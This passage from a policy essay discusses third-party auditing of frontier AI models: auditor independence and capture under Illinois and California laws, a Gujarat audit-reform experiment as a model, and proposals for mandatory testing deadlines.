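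Demand for audits may also create auditors. Europe's Digital Services Act, which Cooley compares with the Illinois law, required yearly audits of the largest online platforms before anyone had done one, and large accountancy firms took on most of the work. But far fewer companies develop frontier AI than need ordinary audits, so an AI auditor might depend on two or three clients for most of its income.

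### Capture by the audited

That dependence makes capture likely. Illinois forbids the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and it bars payment that depends on the audit's result. But the developer still chooses the auditor and decides whether to hire it again the next year. An earlier version of California's AB 1405 would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The signed law bars them from seeking or accepting one only while they are taking part in the audit, though it also has a general rule against conflicts of interest.

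Even investigators who take no fee can need a company's help. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 worth of model access that OpenAI provided free, according to the California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI*. The model METR used came from the same family as those in the attack. A group that could not afford that access would have depended on OpenAI's goodwill to do the work at all, though this does not show that METR went easy on OpenAI.

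An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that better rules can improve audits considerably. Factories there hired and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported illegal emissions as legal. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) had auditors assigned to some factories at random and paid from a central fund, and had other inspectors repeat some of their readings. Those auditors were 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a factory complied, and the factories polluted less.

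Legislators could copy most of this for AI. Anthropic has proposed pooled or government funding for evaluators, and New York already plans to charge developers fees. Repeating the measurement would be harder. A second auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it had promised, much as an inspector can measure a chimney again. But if two auditors disagree about whether a model is safe, no existing instrument can show which is right. The Gujarat reforms would therefore do more to keep auditors honest about compliance than about safety.

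### Permanent delay

Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce told legislators that AB 1405 was "premature" because auditing lacked objective standards, as Citizen Portal reported. But the bill was an attempt to organise the auditing profession. If a state must wait for good auditors before requiring audits, and for good standards before regulating auditors, few firms will have a reason to develop either.

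Bennett reasonably worried that a registry without clear standards would lead to poor audits and breed distrust. A public registration number could make a bad auditor look reliable. The answer is to limit what the auditor certifies. A signed statement that a company ran its promised tests is useful even while the tests are weak, provided nobody presents it as proof that the model is safe.

California's laws prepare auditors but don't require anyone to use them, so they do not overcome the delay by themselves. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that the laws were a first step towards future requirements and that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit". The Illinois deadline creates some of the demand for auditors that California's laws do not. A draft federal bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026 would go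 further and have licensed organisations assess twice a year whether a developer's framework was adequate.

Some developers now want binding tests too. In 2024 Anthropic wrote that it was not obvious what testing standards would be appropriate, and that the way to find out was to build a prototype. In June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory outside testing of models above a computing threshold, and for the government to block or reverse the release of any that did not meet high safety standards. He compared this to the regulation of aircraft. Present tests could support such a system only for dangers that testers can demonstrate, such as cyberattacks.

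A fixed date protects against endless postponement only if the law also states what happens when the standards are late. The EU's Code of Practice has such a rule for missing evaluators, which lets the company proceed but makes it account for the uncertainty. A legislature could apply the same approach to a whole duty. If no official standard existed by the starting date, each developer would have to publish and defend its own method, and an auditor would check that the developer had followed it. Developers who found that burdensome would have a reason to help finish the standard.
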